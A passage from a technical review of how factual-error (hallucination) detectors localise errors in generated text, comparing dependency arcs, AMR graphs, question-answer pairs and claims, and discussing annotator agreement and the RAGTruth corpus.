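Preferring shared arcs helps on the summary pairs, where counting them alone ranks 74.8% of pairs correctly. This is presumably because the summariser copied much of its wording and new arcs were often mistakes. But paraphrases are supposed to change the wording. A correct paraphrase may have more new arcs than a wrong one, and preferring shared arcs then ranks the wrong one higher. The test had only 100 inputs, so each score has a standard error of about four points, and the tie doesn't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

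### Error types in later detectors

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic errors, and errors in noun phrases from errors in predicates. A would count as an intrinsic noun-phrase error, and the "won" in B as an extrinsic predicate error. C has no error to classify, so sorting errors by type doesn't reveal false alarms on synonyms. Measuring those false alarms requires reworded outputs that are known to be correct.

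Arc labels are also a poor guide to the type of a real error. In *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023) mapped the arc model's labels to error classes, so that an unsupported subject arc, for example, indicated an error about a participant. The adapted model reached an average F1 of only about 0.25 over six classes on their dataset of 1,340 sentences from dialogue summaries. People also found the classes hard to assign. Pairs of annotators had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.25 to 0.44 before discussing their disagreements.

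Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) corrupted English translations of Sinhala sentences and trained mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model, to mark the wrong words. Their paper, *Fact over Fiction*, gives scores for each type of error.

| Corruption | Word-marking F1 |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its antonym | 0.934 |
| A number altered | 0.933 |
| A name replaced by another | 0.916 |
| The sentence regenerated with high randomness | 0.828 |
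| Subject and object swapped | 0.804 |

Swaps come last here, whereas Goyal and Durrett counted them among the changes their arc model handled well. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke explain that both swapped words are present in the source and only their roles are wrong. Arc models may have an advantage because they score those roles directly, but the evidence is weak because the two studies used different tasks, models and measures. The swap result also rests on few examples. Only 206 of the 15,000 sentences had a swap as their first corruption, about 40 of them in the test set, and some had a second corruption.

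Obeysekara and Jayatilleke report that their trained detector still does not reliably accept synonyms. The cause is the training labels, which they made by comparing each corrupted sentence with the original translation and marking the words that differed. For regenerated sentences, they excused a word if its spelling was at least 80% similar to a nearby word in the original. "Colour" passes as a variant of "color" with a similarity of 0.91, but "stated" for "said" reaches only 0.60, so it counts as an error. They had no human labels for natural translations, so they could not measure how often the detector wrongly flags synonyms in them.

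Other error analyses also attribute some false alarms to rewording. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) lists it as one of several causes of a fine-tuned language model's false alarms. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector with human labels on 50 samples. In one category, eight of the nine false alarms were faithful paraphrases that triggered a pattern matcher. This is weak evidence about trained detectors, since pattern matching is much cruder.

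Trained detectors that score whole sentences seem to do better. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o rewrite human-written summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning, then scored the originals and rewrites with six detectors. The table shows average scores on summaries of legal judgments.

| Detector | Original | Synonyms | Full paraphrase | Negation |
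|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (sentence classifier) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval (question answering) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore (text alignment) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS (entailment) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore (likelihood of the summary) | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Synonyms changed scores little, except for BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model is to write the summary from the source and so depends on the exact words. Full paraphrases lowered AlignScore and SummaC-Conv much more than synonyms did. On summaries of stories and scientific papers, synonyms changed no detector's average by more than 0.03. But increases and decreases can cancel out in an average, and a sentence score doesn't show whether the detector treated the replaced word as unsupported.

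A factuality score should also change less after a harmless edit than after a real correction. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, took faulty summaries with minimal human corrections and had GPT-4 write harmless variants. For some detectors, the harmless edits changed the score more than the corrections did. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to harmless edits. GPT-4o-mini with a plain rating prompt consistently rated the corrected summaries higher, and its scores changed little after harmless edits.

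GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness, relying on its own knowledge. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases. With accurate sources, it rated the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2%. GPT-4o-mini is small and far behind the models of late 2026, so false alarms on synonyms probably affect mainly small trained detectors, especially those whose labels treat new words as errors.

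### Negation, quantifiers and omissions

Some errors do not produce a faulty arc. In "The museum did not sue the architect", the arcs from the verb to the two parties have the same labels as in the affirmative sentence. The encoder processes the word "not" and can lower the scores of these arcs, but the arcs themselves do not show that the event is denied.

Quantifiers such as "some" and "every" are a worse case, because the method drops the determiner arcs that attach them to their nouns. If an output changed "some roofs" to "every roof", the score could change only through the vectors for "roof" and the other words. Numbers such as "three" have a separate arc type, which the method keeps.

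Negation seems to trouble sentence-level detectors too, though the large drops in the legal results are hard to interpret. GPT-4o was supposed to add negations without changing the meaning. According to the original sentence in one example from Mujahid and colleagues, data-driven solvers learn from observations, usually from large datasets. According to the rewrite, they do not learn from observations, usually from small datasets. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, depending on the dataset, as contradicting the original summary. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence may look contradictory on its own while the summary keeps its meaning. Their example suggests that many rewrites were false, in which case a lower score would be correct.

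Ramprasad and Wallace give a better example of a harmless negation. In one summary, an author mistakenly believed that a test was on a certain day. In the rewrite, the author did not realise that the test was not on the day they thought. The meaning is the same, yet rewrites like this often lowered the scores that MiniCheck and UniEval gave.

The arc model scores only the arcs in the output, so it also can't detect what the output leaves out. Goyal and Durrett give the source "In the morning, he goes jogging" and the output "In the morning". The output gets a high score because the source supports every arc in it. It is useless as a summary, but it isn't an error under the entailment definition, which allows omissions.

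Other omissions create a false statement. If the source were "The museum nearly sued the architect", an output without "nearly" would describe a lawsuit that never happened, but all its arcs would also occur in the source. The automatic method would label them all as supported, so a model trained on these labels learns to accept this kind of error.

Omissions are also difficult for detectors that mark words, because a missing word cannot be marked. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke do not label deletions. The annotation guidelines in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) count a paraphrase as supported when it preserves the overall meaning and lacks only minor details. The study of bug report summaries included removed content as an error type, but its best model for classifying error types had lower recall on removals.

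## Semantic relations as the unit: meaning graphs and question-answer pairs

Dependency arcs describe grammar, so rewording a sentence can change most of its arcs without changing its meaning. Detectors might confuse rewording with error less often if they judged units of meaning instead. Ideally, the unit would be the smallest one that can be true or false on its own. A single word like "architect" is too small to be either, and a whole sentence is too large because part of it can be true while the rest is false. Semantic relations fall between the two. For example, one relation might be that the architect sued someone, and another that someone sued over a leaking roof.

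FactGraph (Ribeiro et al.) represents semantic relations as edges of a graph, and QASemConsistency (Cattan et al.) as short question-answer pairs.

### Graphs of meaning

FactGraph uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph with concepts as its nodes and labelled relations as its edges. Many of the concepts and roles come from PropBank, a dataset of word senses and their participants. The role ARG0 usually belongs to whoever acts, and ARG1 to whoever or whatever the action affects. In simplified form, the graph of the museum sentence is:

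```
sue
├── ARG0 ──> museum
├── ARG1 ──> architect
└── topic ─> leaking roof
```

In the graph of A, "museum" and "architect" swap positions. B adds a second event, "win". AMR ignores much of the grammar, so sentences with different structures can share a graph. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) gives the example of two sentences that define an apple, one with the verb "defined" and the other with the noun "definition". This would help less with C, because AMR removes differences in grammar more than differences in vocabulary. A parser would probably build C's graph around "take" and "court" instead of "sue".

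Graphs of both texts can also reveal an omission that changes the meaning. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, the article reports that Donald Trump has considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, but the summary reports that Trump said he will fire him. In the article's graph, "fire" hangs below "consider", while the summary's graph has no "consider" node.

### Scoring the edges

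FactGraph parses the summary sentence and the five article sentences most similar to it into meaning graphs. ELECTRA, the encoder that the arc model also uses, then processes the texts and the graphs. Ribeiro and colleagues keep ELECTRA's weights fixed and train only small added modules, which have 1.4% as many parameters as ELECTRA. Some of these modules pass information between neighbouring nodes of a graph. The standard version of FactGraph combines the results from the texts and graphs into one verdict on the summary sentence.

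The edge-level version, FactGraph-E, can locate errors. It joins the summary's graph to each of the article's graphs in turn. For each node of the summary's graph, it computes a vector from the graphs and the words the node stands for. A classifier uses the vectors at the two ends of an edge to label the edge factual or non-factual. FactGraph-E labels the whole summary non-factual if at least one edge is non-factual.

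The training labels for edges come from the words that annotators marked as unsupported in the XSum summaries of Maynez and colleagues. An edge counts as non-factual if either end corresponds to a marked word. Under this crude rule, if annotators had marked only the verb in A, every edge attached to "sue" would count as an error, including the correct one to the roof.

The table gives balanced accuracy for judgments of whole XSum summaries. The arc model is Goyal and Durrett's later version, which was also trained on human annotations.

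| Detector | Unit | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Durrett's sentence model | sentence | 65.6% |
| FactGraph | sentence | 74.9% |
| Arc model | dependency arc | 78.7% |
| FactGraph-E | AMR edge | 81.1% |

Judging edges instead of sentences raised FactGraph's accuracy by 6.2 points, while AMR edges beat dependency arcs by only 2.4 points. Part of the gain from smaller units may come from the training data, since labels on individual words carry more information than one label for a whole sentence. The figures also don't measure whether either model flagged the right edges or arcs.

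Ribeiro and colleagues do examine the flagged relations in one case, an article about the police search for a missing woman, Margaret Fleming. According to the summary, she has been missing for six years, and police "have appealed for help in tracing" her. Both models rejected "six years", which the article never mentions. The arc model also rejected the appeal for help, but FactGraph-E accepted it. The article describes the appeal in different words, saying that a detective was keen to speak to anyone who remembered Fleming. The arc model often fails on rewordings like this. The graphs may have helped FactGraph-E avoid the mistake, but a single chosen example can't show how often they help.

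### What the graphs add to the text

Graphs are a poor substitute for the text. On 300 development summaries, FactGraph reached a balanced accuracy of 77.7% with graphs alone, 88.4% with text alone and 91.2% with both. The graphs covered only five article sentences, and AMR leaves out details such as tense, which helps explain why graphs alone did worse.

The kind of graph made little difference. The combined model still reached 90.2% accuracy with dependency graphs in place of AMR. The gap between the two kinds of graph may be noise, because it is smaller than the 1.4 points of accuracy the AMR version lost when it used seven article sentences instead of five.

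Measuring graph overlap alone works about as badly as counting shared words. Smatch, a standard measure of AMR overlap, had a partial correlation of at most 0.13 with human scores on FRANK's test set, the same as a version of ROUGE. FactGraph reached 0.35, but a text-only classifier trained on the same human labels reached 0.32, so most of the improvement over older detectors seems to come from the human labels.

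AMR parsing is also slow and adds its own errors. Preparing 1,000 examples took about 22 minutes with FactGraph's parser on four GPUs, compared with just over two minutes for the arc model's dependency parser. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that comparing AMR graphs becomes unreliable when the parser misreads ambiguous or complex sentences. Small differences between graphs may also be irrelevant to faithfulness.

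Larger language models seem to gain little from AMR. *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan, 2026) fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models with and without AMR graphs in the prompt. On nine tasks with short inputs, two of 36 comparisons showed a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. In one of those two, on an entailment task, the model did better without the graphs.

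Nguyen and colleagues then measured how well the models could predict plain-English descriptions of the relations in a sentence. Adding the AMR graph to the prompt improved the predictions, but a list of the graph's concepts without the relations helped almost as much. Apparently, the models could already get the relations from the sentence.

A small specialised detector may still benefit from meaning graphs. Landes, Herur and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection*, link the AMR graphs of a source and an answer and train a graph network on the linked graphs. On MedHallu, a set of medical answers, the network's F1 was 89.2%, compared with a published 87.7% for GPT-4o, but the network had the advantage of training on part of the same dataset.

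On another medical dataset, HDM-Bench, the network scored 85.0% and GPT-4o 58.7%, but calling every answer unsupported would score 86.3%, because 79 of the 104 test answers are unsupported. The network classifies each answer only as a whole, so it doesn't locate errors.

### From events to questions and answers

QASemConsistency is based on a theory of meaning that goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson. In 1967, Davidson proposed that a sentence about an action refers to an event. In later, "neo-Davidsonian" versions of the theory, each participant and circumstance has its own condition. The museum sentence becomes:

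```
∃e ( Suing(e) ∧ Agent(e, museum) ∧ Theme(e, architect) ∧ Reason(e, leaking roof) )
```

In words, there is an event e in which the museum sues the architect, and the reason for e is the leaking roof. The sentence is true only if a single event meets all the conditions on its type, agent, affected party and reason. Removing a condition from a true statement leaves a weaker statement that is also true, so a detector can test the conditions one by one.

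Annotators would need training to use logical notation or AMR. Cattan and colleagues therefore turn each condition into a question with a short answer, which anyone can read:

- Who sued someone? The museum.
- Who did someone sue? The architect.
- Why did someone sue someone? Over the leaking roof.

In A, the first two answers are swapped, so the source supports neither pair, while the pair about the roof stays correct. B adds "Who won something? The museum" and "What did someone win? Damages", and the source supports neither. C produces questions about taking someone to court, so the detector still has to identify this as suing.

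A parser, a T5 language model with three billion parameters, first writes question-answer pairs for each verb or event noun (such as "death") in a sentence. Gemini 2.0 Flash adds pairs for statements such as "John is a musician", which the parser's training data did not cover. A detector then receives the source and one pair at a time and decides whether the source supports the pair. The output's score is the share of supported pairs.

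*Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) produces questions and answers of this kind for Hebrew, Russian and French.

### The measles summary

Cattan and colleagues compare several methods on an article about a 25-year-old man who died in Swansea during a measles epidemic. Tests confirmed that he had measles, but a post-mortem could not establish whether it was the main cause of his death. An inquest was due to open the following Tuesday.

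According to the generated summary, an inquest has opened into a man's death from measles, after a post-mortem failed to establish how he got the illness. The summary makes three mistakes: it treats measles as the known cause of death, misstates what the post-mortem failed to establish, and puts the opening of the inquest in the past.

The table lists the pairs that Cattan and colleagues print, slightly shortened, with their labels.

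| Event | Question | Answer | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| died | Who died? | a man | yes |
| died | How did someone die? | from measles | no |
| got | Who got something? | a man | yes |
| got | What did someone get? | measles | yes |
| opened | What has been opened? | an inquest | no |
| failed | What failed to do something? | a post-mortem | yes |
| failed | What did it fail to do? | establish how he got ill | no |
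| establish | What didn't establish something? | a post-mortem | yes |
| establish | What didn't it establish? | how he got ill | no |
| examination | Who was examined? | a man who died of measles | yes |
| examination | When was someone examined? | to establish how he got ill | no |
| examination | Why was someone examined? | to establish how he got ill | no |

Six of these twelve pairs are supported. Cattan and colleagues report a score of 7/12 and say they omitted a few pairs from the printed list.

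FActScore (2023) instead has a language model split a text into short claims. It scores the same summary 1/5 because the only supported claim is that a post-mortem took place. The next table shows where each method places the three errors. Annotators of CLIFF, an earlier dataset that includes this summary, chose the marked words.

| Error | Question-answer pairs | Claims | Marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
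| Cause of death | the cause, "from measles" | the whole claim that the man died of measles | none |
| Aim of the post-mortem | what it failed to establish, and its purpose | the whole claim about what it failed to establish | "how he got the illness" |
| Date of the inquest | the opening | the claims that the inquest has opened and that it has been adjourned | none |

The claims catch all three errors, but the unsupported claim about measles is partly true, since a man did die. The question-answer pairs separate his death from its cause, so an editor can see that only "from measles" is wrong. The marked words miss two errors, and the phrase they do cover also correctly implies that the man had measles.

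An older approach generates a question for each noun phrase in the summary and compares the answers found in the summary and the source. It also scores 1/5, partly because the questions, such as one about who died of measles, repeat the summary's mistakes.

The mistake about the aim of the post-mortem appears in four of the pairs and so lowers the score four times. One of the four is malformed, since "to establish how he got ill" does not answer a question about when. Another pair counts as supported although its answer, "a man who died of measles", repeats the false cause of death. The score depends on how many relations an error affects, so 7/12 does not mean that seven twelfths of the summary is right.

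### How much the finer unit gains

For 27% of the verbs and event nouns in Cattan and colleagues' dataset, the source supported some question-answer pairs but not others, so a single label for the whole event would hide which part was unsupported. For the other 73%, all pairs had the same label, so a single label would have been enough.

The dataset contains 3,098 question-answer pairs from news summaries, biographies and answers from search engines. Sentences have an average of 6.3 pairs, compared with 4.1 FActScore claims, so a pair is not much smaller than a claim.

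Cattan and colleagues tested the overall score by asking people which of two summaries of the same article was more faithful, and by how much. The difference in the share of supported pairs correlated at 0.73 with these preferences, compared with 0.11 for CLIFF's marked words. The test included only 37 comparisons, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the gap may come from how careful the annotators were rather than from the unit, because different people labelled the pairs and the words. Agreement among annotators was also higher for the pairs. The test does not show that relations are better than claims, because it did not include claims for summaries. On the biographies, the correlation was 0.71 for pairs and 0.67 for claims, but with only 16 comparisons, this difference is weak evidence that pairs are better.

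These correlations use human labels for the pairs. When GPT-4o judged the pairs instead, the correlation on summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.54. The table shows the balanced accuracy of several detectors on single pairs.

| Detector | Summaries | Biographies | Search answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 70.4% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, pairs turned into statements | 63.7% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
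| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 82.4% | 79.2% |

GPT-4o was best on all three sets, though it is far behind the models of late 2026. MiniCheck, a much smaller model trained to check whole sentences, also did fairly well on question-answer pairs.

Turning the question-answer pairs into statements, such as "John ate something", lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 6.3 points. Cattan and colleagues suggest that questions help because they separate the event from the participant and use words such as "who" and "where" to indicate the role. But Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, wrote the statements, and its mistakes may account for part of the drop. The annotators had no such trouble with statements, since their instructions advised them to rephrase each pair as a statement.

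### Claims and triples

A claim is easy to read and usually makes sense by itself, but a language model may put one relation or several into it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in its error analysis that the model checking the claims repeatedly accepted multi-part claims when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

*RefChecker* (2024) uses triples as its units, each made of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, and labels each triple as entailed, contradicted or neutral. For A, the main triple would be (architect, sued, museum), which fails as a whole. The question-answer method reports two errors for the same swap, one for each party. A single error is arguably a better description, since neither party is wrong without the other. Triples are less convenient for events with more than two participants. "Mary gave John a book" has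 three, so a triple must leave one out or include it in the relation.

*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) reports that RefChecker's agreement with human annotators is 6.8 to 26.1 points higher than that of FActScore and similar methods. This is weak evidence for using triples as the unit, because the methods also differ in how they extract and check their units.

### Whether the parts can stand alone

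Triples keep the two parties to an event together, while question-answer pairs can lose the connection. Suppose the source reads "The museum sued the architect, and the insurer sued the builder", and the output is "The museum sued the builder". The source supports both "Who sued someone? The museum" and "Who did someone sue? The builder", so both pairs pass even though the output is false.

The logical formula shows why this happens. All of its conditions must be true of the same event, but a pair judged alone counts as supported if any event in the source fits it. Cattan and colleagues' annotators could see the full output and tell which lawsuit a pair referred to, but the entailment models in the automatic tests received only the source and the pair. The arc model avoids this problem because its encoder reads the whole output before scoring an arc.

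Question-answer pairs can also lose the relations between events. Cattan and colleagues point out that "John missed the train and arrived late" yields the same pairs as "John arrived late and missed the train", although cause and effect are reversed. Another problem is that an answer can combine a correct detail with a wrong one. If the source says that John's red car was damaged and the output says that his blue car was, the whole answer "John's blue car" counts as unsupported, even though only the color is wrong.

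The detector has even less context when it checks an answer without its question. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir (2025), in *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, split answers into semantic roles and test each one against a reference text from GPT-4. In their example, the answer is that the swimmer Petra van Staveren won a silver medal at the 2008 Olympics in Beijing. The entailment model receives only the fragment "in the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China" and gives a 90.2% probability that it contradicts the reference. The fragment does not mention a swimmer or a medal, so the model scores it without the claim it belongs to. The system combines the entailment score with the generator's own confidence in the words and flags a role if the result is below 0.5.

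Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir entered the semantic-role system in Mu-SHROOM, a shared task on marking unsupported words. The task scores a system by the intersection over union (IoU) between the characters it marks and those that more than half of the annotators marked (*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). The system reached an IoU of 0.358 in English and 0.28 in Arabic.

Loss of context is only one possible reason for these low scores. GPT-4's reference text could be wrong, and roles are often longer than the errors inside them. Suppose annotators mark "silver", "2008" and "Beijing, China" in the swimmer example, a total of 24 characters. A system would be right to reject both roles, but it would then mark "a silver medal" and the whole phrase about the Olympics, a total of 59 characters, and its IoU would be only 0.41.

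### When splitting helps

Smaller units also create more chances for extraction errors. Cattan and colleagues' parser reached an F1 of 75.9% for verbs and 72.4% for event nouns, even with a lenient rule for matching answers, so a fair number of question-answer pairs are missing or wrong before the detector checks anything.

Splitting a text into claims with a language model can be more reliable. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 text segments and the claims made from them. Eleven segments had problems, mostly small changes of meaning, incomplete splits and unresolved pronouns. None of the claims was invented, and no content was missing. Correcting the faulty splits changed those segments' scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120 segments.

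Splitting a claim correctly does not guarantee a better verdict. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) instructed language models to break a claim into parts, find evidence in the source for or against each part, and accept the claim only if the source entailed every part. These instructions raised the average accuracy of four reasoning models by 3.76 points. A smaller test on eight models added the instructions one at a time.

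| Instructions | Search-engine claims | Long answers | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the claim directly | 71.0% | 82.6% | 68.8% |
| Split it into parts | 71.1% | 80.5% | 68.3% |
| Also separate neutral from contradicted parts | 73.1% | 79.5% | 72.3% |
| Also find evidence for each part | 74.5% | 83.1% | 71.6% |

Splitting alone lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points. With all three steps, average accuracy was 2.3 points above the baseline. Distinguishing neutral from contradicted text also appears useful from the table, even though the final verdict merges them. Eliav and colleagues think the distinction makes a model examine the source more closely.

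They also read the reasoning of two models on a small sample. The models handled the evidence correctly for about 70% of the parts without special instructions, and for 97% or more with them. Small units may therefore help mainly because they give the model something specific to look for in the source.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On the PHEMEPlus dataset, splitting claims raised F1 by 0.06 when each part came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On MMM-Fact, noisy parts without matching evidence lowered F1 by 0.07. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier studies also found inconsistent gains, which varied with input length and the strength of the checking model.

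The extra checks also take more time and money. At 6.3 pairs per sentence, a ten-sentence answer needs about 63 judgements, each with the source in the prompt, and the parser must run once for every verb and event noun. CLATTER does all its steps in one response, but Eliav and colleagues report that it still uses significantly more tokens than asking for a verdict directly.

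## Which words are wrong: human marks and how they are scored

Annotators who judge question-answer pairs work through a fixed list of relations. In most datasets for error localisation, annotators instead mark the unsupported words in the output, so they also have to decide where an error begins and ends.

This is fairly easy for B. Deleting "and won damages" leaves a sentence that the source supports, so the error lies in those words. A is harder because two edits can repair it. An editor could swap "architect" and "museum", or change "sued" to "was sued by". An annotator who marks the nouns and one who marks the verb have found the same error, and there is no good reason to prefer either mark.

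Real outputs have the same problem. In an example from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the source passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks for good pictures and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The generator advised an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked this entire phrase. But changing only the two numbers would correct it, and so would changing only "the best pictures" to "good pictures", which involves none of the same words.

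### Marks on words and phrases

Maynez and colleagues collected marks on XSum summaries. In 2021, Cao and Wang released CLIFF, which contains marks on individual words in summaries from later systems.

Annotators who agree about what is wrong may still mark different amounts of text. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some annotators highlight only the main noun of a faulty phrase, some the whole phrase, and others the entire sentence. In B, they could mark "damages", "won damages" or all 68 characters.

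People who mark words also overlook errors. Cattan and colleagues compared their question-answer labels with CLIFF's marks on the same 74 summaries. CLIFF's annotators had left 20 of the summaries unmarked, and the question-answer annotators found unsupported pairs in ten of those. On review, Cattan and colleagues judged that seven of the ten contained an error, two could be read either way and one was correct. So about a third of the unmarked summaries had an error. In one of them, the US suspends talks with Russia that were meant "to broker" an end to hostilities in Syria, but in the source the talks were meant to sustain the end to hostilities. A reader can easily miss a verb like this, but an annotator who has to answer why the US suspended something will probably check it.

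### How far annotators agree

The table collects the agreement figures for different units.

| Dataset | Unit | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIFF | word | kappa | 0.35 |
| FRANK | sentence | kappa | 0.58 |
| Question-answer pairs, search answers | relation | kappa | 0.67 |
| Question-answer pairs, CLIFF summaries | relation | kappa | 0.72 |
| Question-answer pairs, biographies | relation | kappa | 0.78 |
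| RAGTruth | span | percentage | 78.8% |
| RAGTruth | whole response | percentage | 91.8% |

(Cattan and colleagues' text gives 0.79 for the biographies, while their table has 0.78.)

The percentages and the kappas are not comparable. A percentage includes the agreement that annotators would reach by chance, and kappa subtracts it:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
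```

Chance agreement can be very high when errors are rare. In RAGTruth's summaries, about 3% of the words are unsupported. Two people who each marked 3% of the words at random would have a kappa of zero, but they would still agree on about 94% of all words because they would both leave most of the text unmarked.

RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement on whole responses can be roughly converted to a kappa. In the final labels, 43.1% of the responses contain an error. If both annotators flagged that share, they would agree on 51% of the responses by chance, and kappa would be about 0.83. The agreement figure for spans can't be converted this way, because there is no fixed list of spans on which to count chance agreement. Niu and colleagues also do not define when two spans count as consistent.

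Kappas from different datasets are also only loosely comparable, since they depend on how common errors are and how well the annotators were prepared. The fairest comparison in the table is between CLIFF's 0.35 for words and the 0.72 for question-answer pairs, because the pairs come from CLIFF summaries. But the 0.35 covers all of CLIFF, not just the summaries used for the pairs, and Cattan and colleagues gave their crowd workers detailed training and personal feedback. Some of the higher agreement surely still comes from the task itself, because annotators judging a pair only answer yes or no and don't have to choose where an error begins and ends.

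Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark for which annotators gave each sentence one of four labels. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two who agreed would be right at least 92% of the time, so they probably shared some mistakes, although the difference is small.

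### The RAGTruth corpus

RAGTruth matters more than the other datasets because so many detectors train on it or report scores on it. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation whose human marks are detailed enough to evaluate a detector word by word.

Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to each of six language models from 2023, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, and collected 17,790 responses. The three tasks were answering an everyday question from three retrieved passages, summarising a news article, and describing a restaurant or bar from a structured record and customer reviews (data-to-text writing).

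Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects marked each response independently, and a third review followed when their marks differed considerably. The final labels contain 14,289 spans. Errors appear in 68.6% of data-to-text responses, compared with 29.1% in question answering and about 30% in summarisation.

Each span has one of four types, which combine two distinctions. The error either conflicts with the source or is baseless, meaning it adds information the source does not support, and it is either evident or subtle. The examples below are shortened from the paper.

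| Type | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people travelled to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted 500 injured people |
| Subtle conflict | The restaurant is crowded all the time | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

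A would be an evident conflict and B evident baseless information. However, these types do not match the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors, which classifies errors by origin. "Airlifted" is extrinsic, but RAGTruth counts it as a conflict. Baseless information is much more common than conflicts, especially in question answering.

### True additions and empty fields

RAGTruth counts added details as errors if the source does not mention them, even though some may well be true, such as the name of a local officer or a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues argue that language models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date, and that models in applications of this kind are usually instructed not to add unsupported facts.

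They also attach an extra label, "implicit_true", to these spans, so that users with a more lenient standard can leave them out. The label applies to 1,928 spans, or 13.5% of the total. It is most common in question answering, where it covers 29% of the spans, compared with 8% in summarisation.

The other special rule concerns empty fields in the business records. A record might have "null" for outdoor seating, meaning the value is unknown, but the generated text often stated that the restaurant had none. Niu and colleagues mark such statements as evident baseless information, because the records normally use "False" or "No" for a negative. This fits the entailment definition, since a missing value does not support the claim that the restaurant lacks outdoor seating.

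These spans have their own label, "due_to_null", and make up 17.7% of the errors in data-to-text writing. For GPT-4 the share is 59% (209 of 354 spans), so reading an empty field as "no" would remove more than half of its errors on this task. Together, the two special labels cover up to a quarter of all the spans in RAGTruth, so a detector's score depends noticeably on whether it follows the same rules.

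### Errors the annotators missed

Two later projects, both described in *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), re-annotated parts of RAGTruth and found many more errors. For RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 answers and summaries from the test set, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues attribute the tenfold increase to errors that the original annotators missed, but it may have other causes as well. The new annotators may have been stricter about small inferences, or may have split long marks into several short ones, which raises the number of spans without adding errors. High agreement between the original annotators does not rule out many missed errors, because two people can overlook the same error or be equally lenient.

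Yu and colleagues made the second set, RAGTruth-Enhance, from 2,675 test responses covering all three tasks. They had a language model check every response, and its annotations differed from the originals on 1,546 of them (58%). Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these and settled their differences by discussion. They kept the original annotations for the other responses after checking 70 and finding over 98% correct.

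The reviewers report 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels contain. They were also developing a detector that they tested on the new labels, so an independent check would be useful. Still, the results of both projects suggest that the original marks are far from complete.

If annotators miss a real error, it counts as a false alarm when a detector marks it, and the score doesn't show it when the detector misses it too. On RAGTruth++, LettuceDetect, a trained detector that marks words, found only 13.5% of the unsupported characters, although 91.2% of the characters it marked were in fact unsupported. Its recall would have looked much higher if the labels had marked fewer errors.

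### Keeping the disagreement

Most datasets settle disagreements between annotators and publish one set of marks. Mu-SHROOM, a shared task from SemEval-2025, instead gives each part of an answer both a soft label, which is the share of annotators who marked it, and a hard label, which records whether a majority did.

Soft labels are useful for an output like A. Suppose six annotators all notice the swap, but three mark the two names and the other three mark the verb. Each of the three words gets a soft label of 0.5. No word has a majority, so the hard labels record no error, even though every annotator found one. The soft labels still show that something is wrong with these words.

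Soft labels do not show why annotators disagreed. A soft label of 0.5 could mean that half the annotators chose a different boundary, that half overlooked the error, or that half thought the statement was correct.

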